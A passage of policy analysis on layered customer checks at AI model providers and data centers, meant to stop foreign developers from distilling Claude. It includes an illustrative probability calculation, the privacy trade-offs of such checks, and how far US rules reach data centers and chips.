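A foreign developer that wants to distill Claude needs Claude's answers and then chips to train its own model on them, so either check could stop it. As an invented example, suppose the check at the model stops 30% of such projects and the check at the data center stops 50%. If the checks are independent, together they stop 1 − (0.70 × 0.50), or 65%. In practice they would probably stop fewer, because a shell company that deceives Anthropic may also deceive a cloud company. Combining the checks would help more if they relied on different evidence, such as behavior at the model and ownership at the data center.

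Checking customers at both the model and the data center also means more companies hold sensitive records, which a government could combine to learn who uses AI and who builds it. The government could limit this by requiring thorough checks only for very large clusters and the most dangerous model capabilities.

One advantage of checking customers at the data center is that American rules can reach many of the largest ones, though this may not last. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had enough electrical power for a large training run, most of them owned by American technology companies. Foreign operators also want American chips. In late November 2026, Faisal reports, Nvidia announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the US would have to install software that can track its processors for US government audits. But as China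 develops its own AI chips, its companies will depend less on data centers that follow American rules.
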